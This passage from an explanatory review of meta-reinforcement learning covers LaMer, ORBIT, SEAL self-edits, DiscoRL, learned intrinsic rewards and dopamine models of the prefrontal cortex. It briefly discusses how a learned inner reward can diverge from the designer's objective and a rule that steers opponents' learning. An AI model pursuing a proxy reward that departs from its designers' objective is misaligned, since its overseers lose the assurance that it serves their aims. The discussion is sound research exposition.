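| LaMer, first attempt | 42.4 | 44.1 | 67.8 |
| LaMer, within three attempts | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Within three attempts, LaMer beat GiGPO by 11.8 points on Sokoban, 19.3 on MineSweeper and 13.9 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two gains.) On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer's first attempt was worse than GiGPO's, as we would expect if training had taught it to give up some early success to gather information.

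The row with memory is the fairest comparison, because there the conventionally trained model could also read its own earlier attempts and reflections. Memory closed about a third of the gap on Sokoban and a quarter on MineSweeper, but slightly widened it on Webshop. A model trained on single attempts can therefore make some use of its failures, but much less than one trained across attempts.

Part of LaMer's remaining advantage could come from more varied play. Standard training made the model's play more uniform, while LaMer preserved more of the pretrained model's diversity. A model whose play varies more gains more from extra attempts, even if it remembers nothing from earlier ones. Giving LaMer three attempts with its memory wiped between them would measure this effect, but the paper's comparisons don't include that test.

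### What the reflections contribute

When Jiang and colleagues changed what the model could remember between attempts, the results were lopsided:

| Memory between attempts | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier moves only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both (the default) | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Reflections alone did best on all three tasks, perhaps because they are shorter and more focused. The difference was greatest on Sokoban, where the whole board is visible, so an ideal player would learn nothing from a failed attempt. Jiang and colleagues had turned off the model's extended reasoning mode and limited the length of its outputs, so writing a reflection also gave it more room to work out a plan. In MineSweeper, by contrast, the mines stay in the same places when the board restarts, so hitting one shows where it will be in the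 next attempt.

A reflection isn't always a sound explanation of why the next attempt goes better. In one MineSweeper reflection in the paper, the model recommends a cell because it touches no revealed cell, then mentions a revealed number next to that cell.

The best discount also depended on the task. A discount of 0.6 worked best on Sokoban and Webshop, while 0.9, which gives early exploration more credit, helped on MineSweeper. LaMer took about twice as long to train as the standard methods because the attempts at one task have to run one after another.

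LaMer kept its lead when Jiang and colleagues made the games harder. It was 10 points ahead on Sokoban with the most boxes they tried, and 5 points ahead on MineSweeper with the most mines. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, they trained on four kinds of chore and tested on two others. LaMer succeeded at cooling an object and putting it away 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for standard training, and at moving two objects 50.2% of the time, compared with 36.0%. But one of the training chores was heating an object and putting it away, so the model may have reused much of that routine for the cooling chore.

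### Games that were absent from training

To separate learning from this sort of reuse, *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on games they had never played. The models trained on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The test games were mazes and Mastermind, in which the player deduces a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. The model played three episodes of each task and could read everything that had happened so far. Its reward was the number of episodes it won. Unlike LaMer, this method, called ORBIT, does not prompt the model to write a reflection.

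The comparison model trained on the same five games but earned its reward for single episodes. These are the success rates in the third episode for Qwen3-8B, on 256 versions of each test game:

| | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 22% | 27% |
| Single-episode training | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

These figures count only wins in the third episode, while LaMer's count a win in any of three attempts. They are better evidence of learning because extra chances to win by luck can't raise them. ORBIT's success rate also rose with each episode, while the comparison model's levelled off or fell.

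Single-episode training produced 23 of the 33 points gained in the maze, so the results there are less favourable to ORBIT than they first appear. It also accounts for most of the change in exploration. In the second episode, after failing the first, the pretrained model visited 1.6 new states on average, the single-episode model 4.1 and ORBIT 4.7. In Mastermind, single-episode training gave no benefit. ORBIT's large gain there may be partly due to its training on Wordle, which also requires the player to deduce a hidden sequence from feedback.

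In one maze, the trained model failed twice, summarised both routes in its reasoning and then turned right at a spot where it had previously gone up. It could have been following a general strategy from training, such as "after a failure, try a different turn". The improvement would still be real, because a strategy for gathering and using information is a learning procedure. Behaviour that didn't depend on what happened in the earlier episodes would count against learning.

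An experimenter could check this by giving the model the transcript of a different maze. Its performance should drop if it is learning from the transcript and stay the same if it only recalls fixed moves. Demircan and colleagues ran this type of control when they asked Llama to predict another agent's moves on a grid. Its predictions got worse when they replaced the rewards with random ones and left the moves unchanged, so it had been using the rewards.

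Larger models gained more from ORBIT, mostly in later episodes. For this comparison, Lin and colleagues reported results from the best point in each training run, judged by third-episode success, so the figures are probably somewhat too high. They also trained on only five games, and stopped at three episodes because longer histories would not have fitted in the model's input.

Work on more practical tasks gives similar results. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) trains search agents across several attempts, with reflections, and reports that they outperform agents trained only on final outcomes. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model writes mathematical proofs and can consult a textbook as it works. Before reinforcement learning, 51.5% of its proofs were correct with a textbook and 55.7%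 without one. After training, this approach was the best of the five methods tested, including on textbooks and subjects absent from training.

### Attempts inside a single answer

A model that reasons at length before answering also makes something like a series of attempts. It may start with one approach, write "wait" and try another. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats each of these blocks of reasoning as an episode and each problem as a new task, which makes reasoning a case of meta-reinforcement learning.

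Standard training rewards only the final answer. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right if it has to answer after one block of reasoning, 50% after two and 80% after three. Another model has chances of 30%, 30% and 80%. Both earn the same reward for their final answers, but the second model's middle block did not improve its chance of success. Qu, Yang and colleagues measure this difference with cumulative regret, which is the gap between the best achievable chance of success and the model's own, summed over all blocks.

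They used this idea to examine a 32-billion-weight model derived from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They cut its reasoning short at various points and made it answer. When its reasoning took 6 to 10 blocks, accuracy improved as it went on. When it took 41 to 45, accuracy did not rise steadily and sometimes fell, so training on final answers had produced long reasoning without reliable progress. For the same amount of computation, stopping earlier and taking a majority vote over several answers worked better.

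Regret is impossible to train on directly, because nobody knows the best achievable chance. Qu, Yang and colleagues instead add a reward for progress. If c is the reasoning so far, z is the next block and J is the chance of a correct answer when the model has to stop and answer, the bonus is

$$r_{\text{prg}}(z;c)=J(c,z)-J(c)$$

A block that raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.5 receives a bonus of 0.2, and one that lowers the chance receives a negative bonus. On five mathematics benchmarks, training with this bonus raised one small model's average score from 54.5 to 55.9, while standard training raised it to 55.0. A second model went from 44.9 to 47.1 with the bonus and to 46.0 without it. The paper correctly describes its gains as two to three times those of standard training, but the difference is only about one percentage point. It also reports that the method needed about a third fewer tokens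 than standard training to reach the same performance. Both models had already been through reinforcement learning or had learned from models that had, which left less room for improvement.

This is learning in a looser sense than in MineSweeper, because the model receives no new evidence from the world between blocks. It can only work out more of what follows from the question and what it already knows.

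### Training a model to write its own lessons

In all the experiments above, the model's weights stay fixed during a task. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL whose inner loop changes the weights. The reward is how well the model performs after a weight update, so reinforcement learning optimises a learning process in the most literal sense.

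Given a passage of text, C, the model writes a "self-edit", SE, such as a list of facts that follow from the passage. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on this text turns the weights θ into θ′. The updated model then answers questions, τ, about the passage without being able to see it, and its score gives the reward:

$$\theta'=\text{FineTune}(\theta,\text{SE}),\qquad \max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(C,\tau)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{SE}\sim \text{LM}_\theta(\cdot\mid C)}\big[r(\text{SE},\tau,\theta)\big]$$

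The outer loop then discards θ′ and trains the original model to write more self-edits like the ones that worked. The reward depends on both θ and the text, because a self-edit that helps the current model may be useless to a later version. Zweiger and colleagues therefore had to score new self-edits with the current model at each stage. They found standard policy-gradient methods unstable, so they used a simpler method that samples several self-edits and fine-tunes the model on the successful ones. This amounts to the slot-machine update with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline.

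The table gives the percentage of questions that a 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly after fine-tuning on one passage or on 200 together. The model did not have access to the passages when answering.

| Fine-tuning material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own text, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
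| Passage and text by GPT-4.1, a larger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's own text, after reinforcement learning (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The outer loop added 7.3 points with one passage and 2.8 with 200. It partly taught the model to write in more detail. Simply asking for longer self-edits also helped, though reinforcement learning then improved the results by a similar amount again.

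In a second experiment, a 1-billion-weight model had to solve ARC puzzles by inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. It chose how to vary the examples, such as by rotating or flipping them, and chose settings such as the learning rate. Its choices led to a correct answer 20% of the time before reinforcement learning and 72.5% after. But the test had only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each, and Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that a good hand-designed configuration could solve. Since one configuration worked for all of them, the model may have learned good general settings rather than how to adapt its learning to each puzzle.

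SEAL fits the tuned-algorithm claim, although its inner loop is supervised learning. The outer loop leaves gradient descent unchanged and improves the training data and settings it uses. The model can retain what it learns after the input is gone, but new learning interferes with earlier learning. When Zweiger and colleagues applied a series of self-edits, performance on earlier passages gradually declined. Scoring each self-edit also took 30 to 45 seconds because it required fine-tuning and testing a model.

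*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit more broadly than SEAL did, as any executable procedure by which a system modifies itself, which could include rewriting the software around the model. Its experiments, like SEAL's, limit self-edits to training data and settings. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves, classes SEAL as meta-learning because one process updates the model and another improves how the model produces those updates.

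An agent could also keep its experience as text and use weight updates to get better at reading it. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares adaptation through context, through weights and through both. Its results suggest that reinforcement learning can refine how agents use their stored experience. If so, a weight update would improve the in-context learner as well as store new information.

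## Experiments that optimise the learning rule or the reward

SEAL did not change gradient descent itself, but other researchers have let an outer loop redesign the rule that turns rewards into weight changes, or the reward itself. These experiments clearly have two levels, because engineers build both. It is less clear how well a discovered rule works on tasks unlike those that shaped it, and how the reward an agent learns from relates to the objective its designers care about.

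### Differentiating through training

An outer loop that tunes a learning rule has to estimate how a slightly different rule would have changed the result. A meta-gradient gives this estimate by calculus. Let η stand for the adjustable numbers in the rule, θ′ for the agent's weights after an update, which depend on η, and J for the updated agent's return. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{dJ}{d\eta}=\nabla_{\theta'}J(\theta')\cdot\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\eta}$$

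The first factor is how the return would change if the updated weights were slightly different. The second is how the weights would have differed under a slightly different rule.

An agent plays the slot machine whose levers pay out with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and its step size η is currently 1. If it pulls left and wins, its weight moves to 0.5η. A larger step would have raised the expected payout of its next pull, by 0.047 per unit of η. If it pulls right and wins, the update moves the weight the wrong way, and a larger step would have lowered the expected payout at the same rate. Left wins make up 35% of first pulls and right wins 15%, and losses change nothing. The average meta-gradient is therefore about 0.009, so the outer loop raises the step size a little.

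Xu, van Hasselt and Silver applied the idea to Atari video games in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their outer loop adjusted the discount factor while the agent learned. In some runs it also adjusted a setting that balances the rewards an agent receives against its own estimates of later reward. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020), the outer loop learned the target that the agent trained towards. Across 57 Atari games, this method was slow at first but eventually overtook the hand-designed algorithm it started from. The agent trained separately on each game, so the experiment didn't test whether a target learned in one game would help in another.

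A learning rule that looks good after one update may be bad over many. On the slot machine, a large step size helps on average after the first pull, but over many pulls it can leave the agent stuck on the wrong lever after a few lucky wins. To account for these later effects, the outer loop has to differentiate through all the updates in between. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* that such gradients can explode because learning amplifies small disturbances. Researchers usually differentiate through only some of the updates, which Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* as a source of bias.

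Evolution strategies avoid the chain. They add random noise to the numbers in the rule, train an agent with each noisy version and move the rule towards the versions whose agents scored best. The method needs only a final score from each agent, but takes many training runs.

### A learning rule in a second network

Most hand-designed algorithms, such as temporal-difference learning, specify what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. In DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*), the outer loop determines both. DiscoRL scales up an approach from *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), which learned an update rule on toy environments. Agents trained with that rule then achieved non-trivial scores on Atari games.

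An agent in DiscoRL outputs action probabilities and extra predictions that have no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, serves as the learning rule. As Gaspard explains in *GREMLIN* (2026), the meta-network takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the action probabilities and the predictions. The agent then updates its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets.

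Discovery goes through these steps:

1. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it is a random learning rule.
2. A large population of agents learns in parallel. Each agent has its own environment, but all of them use the same meta-network.
3. The outer loop estimates how well the agents perform and uses the meta-gradient to adjust the meta-network.
4. New agents replace old ones after lifetimes of 20 to 200 million steps, so the rule has to work for beginners as well as for experienced agents.
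5. At the end, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents in other environments.

The last step resembles a frozen-weights test, except that the learning rule stays fixed while the agent's weights change as it learns.

Oh and colleagues discovered a first rule, Disco57, on a standard set of 57 Atari games. They then used it to train agents on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds, neither of which had been used in discovery. For a second rule, Disco103, they added both sets to the discovery environments. They also tested both rules on the games Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing algorithms on a number of these benchmarks, and that the rule improved with more, and more varied, environments. The results outside Atari are better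 evidence for a general learning rule, because Disco57 was discovered on the Atari games.

During discovery, the extra predictions came to carry information about events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and how undecided the agent would become about its actions. Nobody had told the agents to predict these things. An ordinary value estimate adds all future rewards into one number, so it doesn't distinguish one large reward from many small ones.

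Engineers built both of DiscoRL's loops, but no line of code specifies the inner measure, which is the quantity that the agent's updates should increase. The outer loop improves the learning rule according to reward, but the agent's weights follow the meta-network's targets, which depend on the agent's recent experience and its own predictions.

### A small independent test

Gaspard tested the released version of Disco103 on six human-designed games, alongside DQN, a widely used algorithm that learns to estimate the future reward of each action. He also used the DiscoRL procedure to discover his own rule on sixteen games in which random neural networks determined the rewards and the effects of actions. The table gives the average final score of five agents per game after 4 million steps. Higher scores are better.

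| Game | Rule from random games | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN beat Disco103 on four of the six games. The last four are Atari games that were also used to discover Disco103, but the agents in that process learned from images. Gaspard's agents were small networks that received the contents of the game's memory, and they trained for a fiftieth as long as the Atari agents in DiscoRL's published evaluation. The Disco103 agents also sampled actions from their probabilities, while DQN always took the action it rated highest. The test therefore doesn't contradict the results of Oh and colleagues, but it suggests that the rule's advantage depends on the kind of agent and the length of training.

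Gaspard's own rule did better than the untrained meta-network on all 26 games he tried, including ten that were not used in discovery. What a rule learns from tasks made from random networks can therefore carry over to ordinary games. But the rule could be unreliable. On Space Invaders, three of its agents scored between 271 and 284, and the other two scored 19 and 34. Gaspard suggests that his games, with short episodes and a reward at every step, gave the rule little training on problems like Acrobot, where an agent has to build up momentum long before it reaches the goal. His agents also had far less experience during discovery, taking 225 million steps, while Disco57 needed about 34 billion to reach its best reported form.

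### Which methods produce rules that generalise

A learning rule can also be represented by a formula instead of a neural network. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched over formulas for the quantity that an agent's updates minimise. Starting from scratch on simple tasks, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, which also appeared in the weights of the small transformers described earlier. Starting from DQN, it found variants that generalised well to other tasks, and people could see what had changed by reading the formulas.

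Goldie and colleagues compared several approaches directly. They trained neural networks to act as part of a learning algorithm, then "distilled" these networks by training another network, or fitting a formula, to imitate them. They also asked a language model to write the same component as code, starting from a hand-designed version and revising it based on earlier scores. The table shows which approach did best for each of four components, counting distilled networks as neural networks.

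| Component that the outer loop designed | Number of inputs | Best on the training environments | Best on new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on large changes to the policy | 7 | Neural network | Language model's code |
| Simple optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes | 8 | Language model's code | Language model's code |
| Complex optimiser without memory | About 20 | Neural network | Neural network |
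| Complex optimiser with memory | 20 | Neural network | Language model's code |

The language model's code often generalised best because it stayed close to an algorithm that people had designed for general use. For the optimiser with memory, its best proposal was very similar to Adam, the standard optimiser it had started from. That proposal also used a learning rate tuned separately for each environment, including the new ones, which gave it some information about the test. For the complex optimiser without memory, the language model failed badly because it couldn't make good use of all the inputs.

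Distilling a neural network into another of the same size often improved generalisation slightly without requiring extra experience. Fitting a formula to the network rarely helped, although earlier work had suggested that formulas should generalise better. Goldie and colleagues ran each discovery process only once because of the expense, so another run could change some of these rankings.

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson used language models to search for update rules unlike those of familiar algorithms. The models wrote complete rules as code, rewrote parts of them and combined pairs of them, under instructions that banned several standard ingredients, including temporal-difference learning. The researchers trained 25 agents with each candidate rule, five in each of five environments, and the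 rule's score determined whether it stayed in the population. One generation took about 30 hours on four large graphics processors.

The two best rules trained a model of the environment and learned from short plans made with it. They did well on some tasks and poorly on others. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the better rule scored 248, against 95 for the best standard algorithm. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it scored 1,604, against 4,595 for the best standard algorithm. The evolutionary search used neither task, but the researchers tuned the evolved rules' settings on each environment before the final test. The researchers describe the rules as new combinations of existing mechanisms rather than fundamentally new kinds of update.

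The outer measure that guided the search influenced these rules because it counted only the best score an agent reached at any point in training. A rule was not penalised if its agents got worse afterwards, and they often did. When Sygkounas and colleagues added a temporal-difference value estimate to one rule, its results varied less from run to run, but its peak scores fell, so it did worse on the outer measure.

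### When other agents are learning too

DiscoRL's agents learned in environments that stayed the same as the agents improved. When a partner is also learning, it changes its behaviour in response to the agent, so the environment each learner faces keeps changing. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used Disco103 to train agents in cooperative tasks of this kind and compared it with MAPPO, a hand-designed algorithm for training several agents together.

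A team's score can rise even if only the agent's partner improves. Luo and Li therefore saved copies of the agent and its partner before and after training and tested all four pairings. In a short navigation experiment, training raised the team's return by 1.07. But when they paired the trained agent with the untrained partner, the return was 0.12 lower than when both were untrained. The agent had become slightly worse at working with the untrained partner, and the team's gain came from the partner's improvement and from the two adapting to each other.

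When trained for eight times as long, Disco103 overtook MAPPO on the navigation task, both with its own partner and with unfamiliar ones. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen, agents trained by MAPPO scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners and got in each other's way less often. So a rule discovered with single agents can be useful among other learners, though it may need long training.

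Mutual adaptation helped in some tasks and hurt in others. Luo and Li tested its effect by running versions in which the partner learned just as much, but in a separate copy of the world. This separation made Disco103's results much worse in a flocking task where agents shelter each other from the wind. In navigation, it raised the share of tasks that Disco103's agents completed with unfamiliar partners from 46% to 56%. Luo and Li present several findings as laws, which is premature for results from a few simulated tasks. They acknowledge that Disco103 and MAPPO differed in more than their learning rules, for example in network size and in how they reused old experience.

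Lee and colleagues included other learners in the outer loop. Their system, DUOS, finds a learning rule for repeated two-player games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The rule receives only the agent's own payoffs and experience, which includes the opponent's moves. To avoid exploding gradients, the outer loop adds noise to the rule's updates and makes the updates that preceded high returns more likely, just as the policy gradient does with actions.

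DUOS had the highest average score across the games in a tournament against other methods for influencing how an opponent learns, some of which could observe their opponents' policies. Lee and colleagues say that the rule's behaviour is consistent with steering its opponents' learning, which nobody had specified as an aim. However, the outer measure partly built in the cooperation between two copies of the rule, because training credited each copy with the average of both payoffs when they played each other. Mutual cooperation pays each player 3, while exploitation pays one player 5 and the other 0, an average of 2.5. Exploiting a copy of itself would therefore have lowered the rule's score in training, even though the exploiting agent would have received more.

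### A policy that teaches another policy

In most of these experiments, the outer loop produces a rule that then stays fixed. *Reinforcement Teaching* (Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a policy, called the teacher, that keeps intervening while another system, called the student, learns. The teacher might choose where in a maze the student starts its next episode, or how large a step the student's optimiser takes.

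This makes teaching an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The state is the student's current weights, θ, and the teacher's action changes the conditions under which the student learns next. If m(θ) is the student's performance and m* is the level it should reach, the teacher's reward at each step before the student gets there is

$$r=-1+m(\theta')-m(\theta)$$

The −1 gives the teacher a reason to finish quickly. The rest is a bonus for progress, similar to the one that Qu, Yang and colleagues gave for useful blocks of reasoning. If the student's performance goes from 0.2 to 0.5, then 0.4, then 0.8, the bonuses are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4. They add up to 0.6, which is the final performance minus the initial one. The bonus speeds up the teacher's learning, and it doesn't change which teaching policy is best, because the teacher can't collect extra reward by making the student worse and then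 better again.

A network's weights are hard to interpret, even for another network, so Lewandowski and colleagues gave the teacher a sample of the student's inputs and outputs instead. In a small navigation task with four rooms, they measured the area under the student's learning curve, which is larger when the student learns faster. The area was 26.5 when the teacher used the inputs and outputs and 2.1 when it used the raw weights.

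Teachers could also improve on Adam with its best fixed step size. One teacher practised on randomly generated classification problems and then helped students learn to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, including students with a kind of network it had never taught. On CIFAR, a harder set of photographs, a fixed step size worked better than the teacher. Like the networks of 2016, a teacher works best on tasks similar to those it trained on. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that the practice problems did not represent the difficulties of CIFAR.

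### Choosing the reward an agent learns from

The teacher's bonus is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Rewards without this guarantee can still help an agent score higher on its designer's objective. Ackley and Littman showed an early version of this in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991), a simulation of creatures that had to find food and avoid predators. Each creature inherited two networks. One chose its actions and learned during its life, while the other stayed fixed and scored how good the current situation was. A rise in that score rewarded the creature's last action.

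The scoring network evolved instead of being written by hand. Creatures that ate enough and stayed alive had offspring, which inherited their networks with random changes. The outer measure was survival and reproduction, and the inner measure was the score from the inherited network. Populations that could both learn and evolve lasted longer than those that could do only one.

Singh, Lewis and Barto turned this idea into a formal problem in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) and developed it further, with Sorg, in 2010. Let F(h) be the designer's score for an agent's whole lifetime h, and let A(r) be a learning agent that trains on reward r. The optimal reward problem is to find

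$$r^*=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb E_{M\sim p(M)}\;\mathbb E_{h\sim (A(r),\,M)}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here 𝓡 is the set of candidate rewards and p(M) is the distribution of tasks. The designer scores lifetimes by F, but the agent learns only from r. If 𝓡 includes a reward that gives the agent the designer's score, then r* does at least as well as that reward on the tasks in p(M).

In one experiment by Singh, Lewis and Barto, an agent lived in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and thirst returned at random. The designer's score counted the time steps on which the agent was not hungry. Of the many rewards they tried, the best ones were also lower when the agent was thirsty, although thirst was not part of the score. Agents that learned from these rewards were hungry less often than agents that learned from the obvious reward,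 which depended only on hunger.

### Why a limited learner needs a different reward

Sorg, Singh and Lewis argued in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010) that if an agent does better with a reward other than the designer's score, that reward must be compensating for some limit in the agent. If an agent always found the policy with the highest expected total reward over its lifetime, rewarding it with the designer's score would produce the highest possible expected score, and no other reward could do better.

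In a simplified version of the food and water task, for example, the agent can eat, drink or wait at each step. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, each meal makes it thirsty, and a drink removes the thirst. The designer measures success by the number of meals. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each meal and a chosen reward for each drink, whether or not it is thirsty.

Suppose the agent's discount factor is 0, so that it learns only about immediate rewards. If drinking earns nothing, a thirsty agent expects the same reward from all three actions and picks one at random. It takes three steps on average to have a drink and one more to eat, which makes 25 meals in 100 steps. With any drinking reward between 0 and 1, the agent drinks when thirsty, eats when it isn't, and gets 50 meals. With a drinking reward of 2, it prefers drinking to eating and never has a meal.

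| Reward for each drink | Meals per 100 steps, discount factor 0 | Meals per 100 steps, discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

The agent with a discount factor of 0.9 doesn't need a reward for drinking, because it can learn that a drink leads to a meal. So the best reward depends on the learner as well as the task. For example, an agent with little time to learn may need a reward for visiting new places, and one that can't remember where it has been may need a reward for keeping to a landmark it can recognise.

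### Learning the reward by meta-gradient

Singh, Lewis and Barto compared candidate rewards by running agents with each one, which becomes impractical when there are many possibilities. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng, Oh and colleagues instead represented the reward as a neural network and trained it by meta-gradient. The agent's policy learned only from the network's rewards, while the outer loop adjusted the network to increase the environment's reward over the agent's whole lifetime of many episodes.

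The reward network had a memory that lasted for the whole lifetime, so it could reward the same event differently at different times. In one task, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place in a set of rooms throughout a lifetime. The network learned to reward exploring until the agent found the goal, and to reward returning to it afterwards. In another task, the values of two objects swapped at regular intervals. The learned reward kept the agent from committing fully to the better object, which made it easier for the agent to switch to the other one when the values swapped.

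A reward of this kind encodes knowledge about how to learn. It depends on what happens in the environment, not on which action caused it, so the reward also transferred to agents that used a different learning algorithm or had their actions rearranged. An RL²-type network stores similar knowledge about exploring in the policy itself, so rearranging its actions would disrupt that knowledge.

Someone who looked only at the inner reward in these experiments could easily be wrong about the designer's objective. It is a separate question whether the agent comes to want what its reward measures.

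The outer loop also doesn't fully determine the inner reward. In the table, rewards of 0.01 and 0.99 for a drink produce the same number of meals, so a search based on meals could select either. But the two agents behave differently if they move to a place where meals are half the size and earn a reward of 0.5, and continue learning with a discount factor of 0. The agent that earns 0.01 for a drink still eats whenever it can, while the agent that earns 0.99 soon stops eating and drinks at every step.

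## Evidence from brains and from evolution

Engineers built both learning loops in DiscoRL and in the experiments with learned rewards. Biology has two possible examples of two-level learning that nobody designed. Within one brain, slow changes in the connections between neurons may train a network that then learns quickly through changes in its activity. Across generations, natural selection has shaped brains that learn during a lifetime. The brain example is evidence about whether training on reward tends to produce learners. People mostly cite evolution to predict what goals trained systems will have.

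### Dopamine as a training signal

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others. In the standard theory, short bursts of it carry a reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Temporal-difference learning uses the same kind of error. The dopamine signal strengthens or weakens the connections between neurons (synapses) in a region called the striatum, so that actions with better results than expected become more likely.

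Two groups of findings fit this theory badly. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, track recent choices and rewards and use them to estimate what each option is worth. That looks like a complete reinforcement learning procedure, separate from the one that dopamine drives. Dopamine signals also sometimes reflect knowledge of how a task works, which an animal could not get just by associating actions with rewards.

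*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018) suggests that the dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex. It treats the prefrontal cortex and the regions connected to it as a recurrent network that receives information about recent actions and rewards. It assumes that dopamine adjusts the network's synapses by ordinary reinforcement learning, and that an animal meets a series of related tasks. Under the same conditions, the artificial networks of 2016 had developed learning procedures of their own. If the brain works this way, dopamine slowly sets the synapses over many tasks, and the activity of the prefrontal network then carries out a second, faster learning procedure within each task.

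### What the simulations reproduce

To test the idea, Wang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on tasks from six sets of earlier experiments, fixed the weights, and compared the results with those from animals and people.

In one task, monkeys looked at one of two targets to get juice, and the chance of juice at each target changed from time to time. The monkeys divided their choices between the targets roughly in proportion to the juice they had received from each, and neurons in their prefrontal cortex encoded the last choice, the last reward and the current value of the targets. The trained network divided its choices in the same way, and its units encoded the same quantities.

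In another experiment, people chose between two options whose payoffs were sometimes stable and sometimes volatile. They learned faster in the volatile periods, and so did the network. Its learning rates within the task were orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 that the training algorithm used to change its weights.

The model also explains how dopamine could reflect knowledge of a task. In one experiment, one of two targets, left or right, gave juice, and occasionally they swapped. After a monkey found that one target had changed, its dopamine response to the other changed too, even before it tried that target again. Simple association can't produce this. In the model, the prefrontal network supplies the expected reward from which dopamine neurons compute their error. Once the network has learned that the targets always swap together, its expectations for both change at once, and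 so does the error signal.

In the two-room task, people and rats tend to behave as if they look ahead, and the network did too. Its prediction errors closely matched those of an algorithm that plans with a model of the task (r² = 0.89) and had almost no relation to those of an algorithm that just repeats rewarded actions. This analysis used one of eight trained networks. As in 2016, the network could have learned the right responses without planning.

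Harlow's monkeys had six tries with each pair of objects before he replaced both. At first they were slow to learn which object hid the food, but after long practice they needed only one try with a new pair. The network's learning curves were much like the monkeys' at several stages of training, but its curves average only the 14 of 50 runs that reached top performance.

The last simulation reproduced the results of experiments that control dopamine directly. Researchers used light to block dopamine when a lever delivered food, and animals then chose that lever less. Triggering dopamine when a lever failed to deliver food made animals choose it more. The standard explanation is that dopamine changed the animals' synapses. Wang and colleagues gave their network the prediction error as an input, altered that input artificially, and got the same shifts in preference with the weights fixed. Dopamine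 may therefore both train the synapses and serve as an input, as reward did in the 2016 networks.

Similar behaviour is weak evidence of a similar mechanism, because the tasks themselves favour certain behaviour. Any good learner should learn faster when payoffs are volatile, for example. The dopamine results are stronger evidence, because they concern a signal inside the system that the training did not directly reward. But Wang and colleagues looked only for qualitative effects, and most of their simulations represented the whole prefrontal cortex as one uniform network. NeuWrite West's *How the brain learns to learn* points out that they did not show that a real prefrontal cortex works this way. They did propose tests of their theory, which predicts that disrupting dopamine during early training should interfere with the later ability to look ahead, and that damaging the prefrontal cortex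 should remove the knowledge of task structure from dopamine signals.

### Blocking plasticity in mice

A more direct way to separate the two levels is to stop synapses from changing, just as a frozen-weights test keeps an artificial network's weights fixed. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues came close to this in mice in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023). The orbitofrontal cortex is a part of the prefrontal cortex that encodes the value of options.

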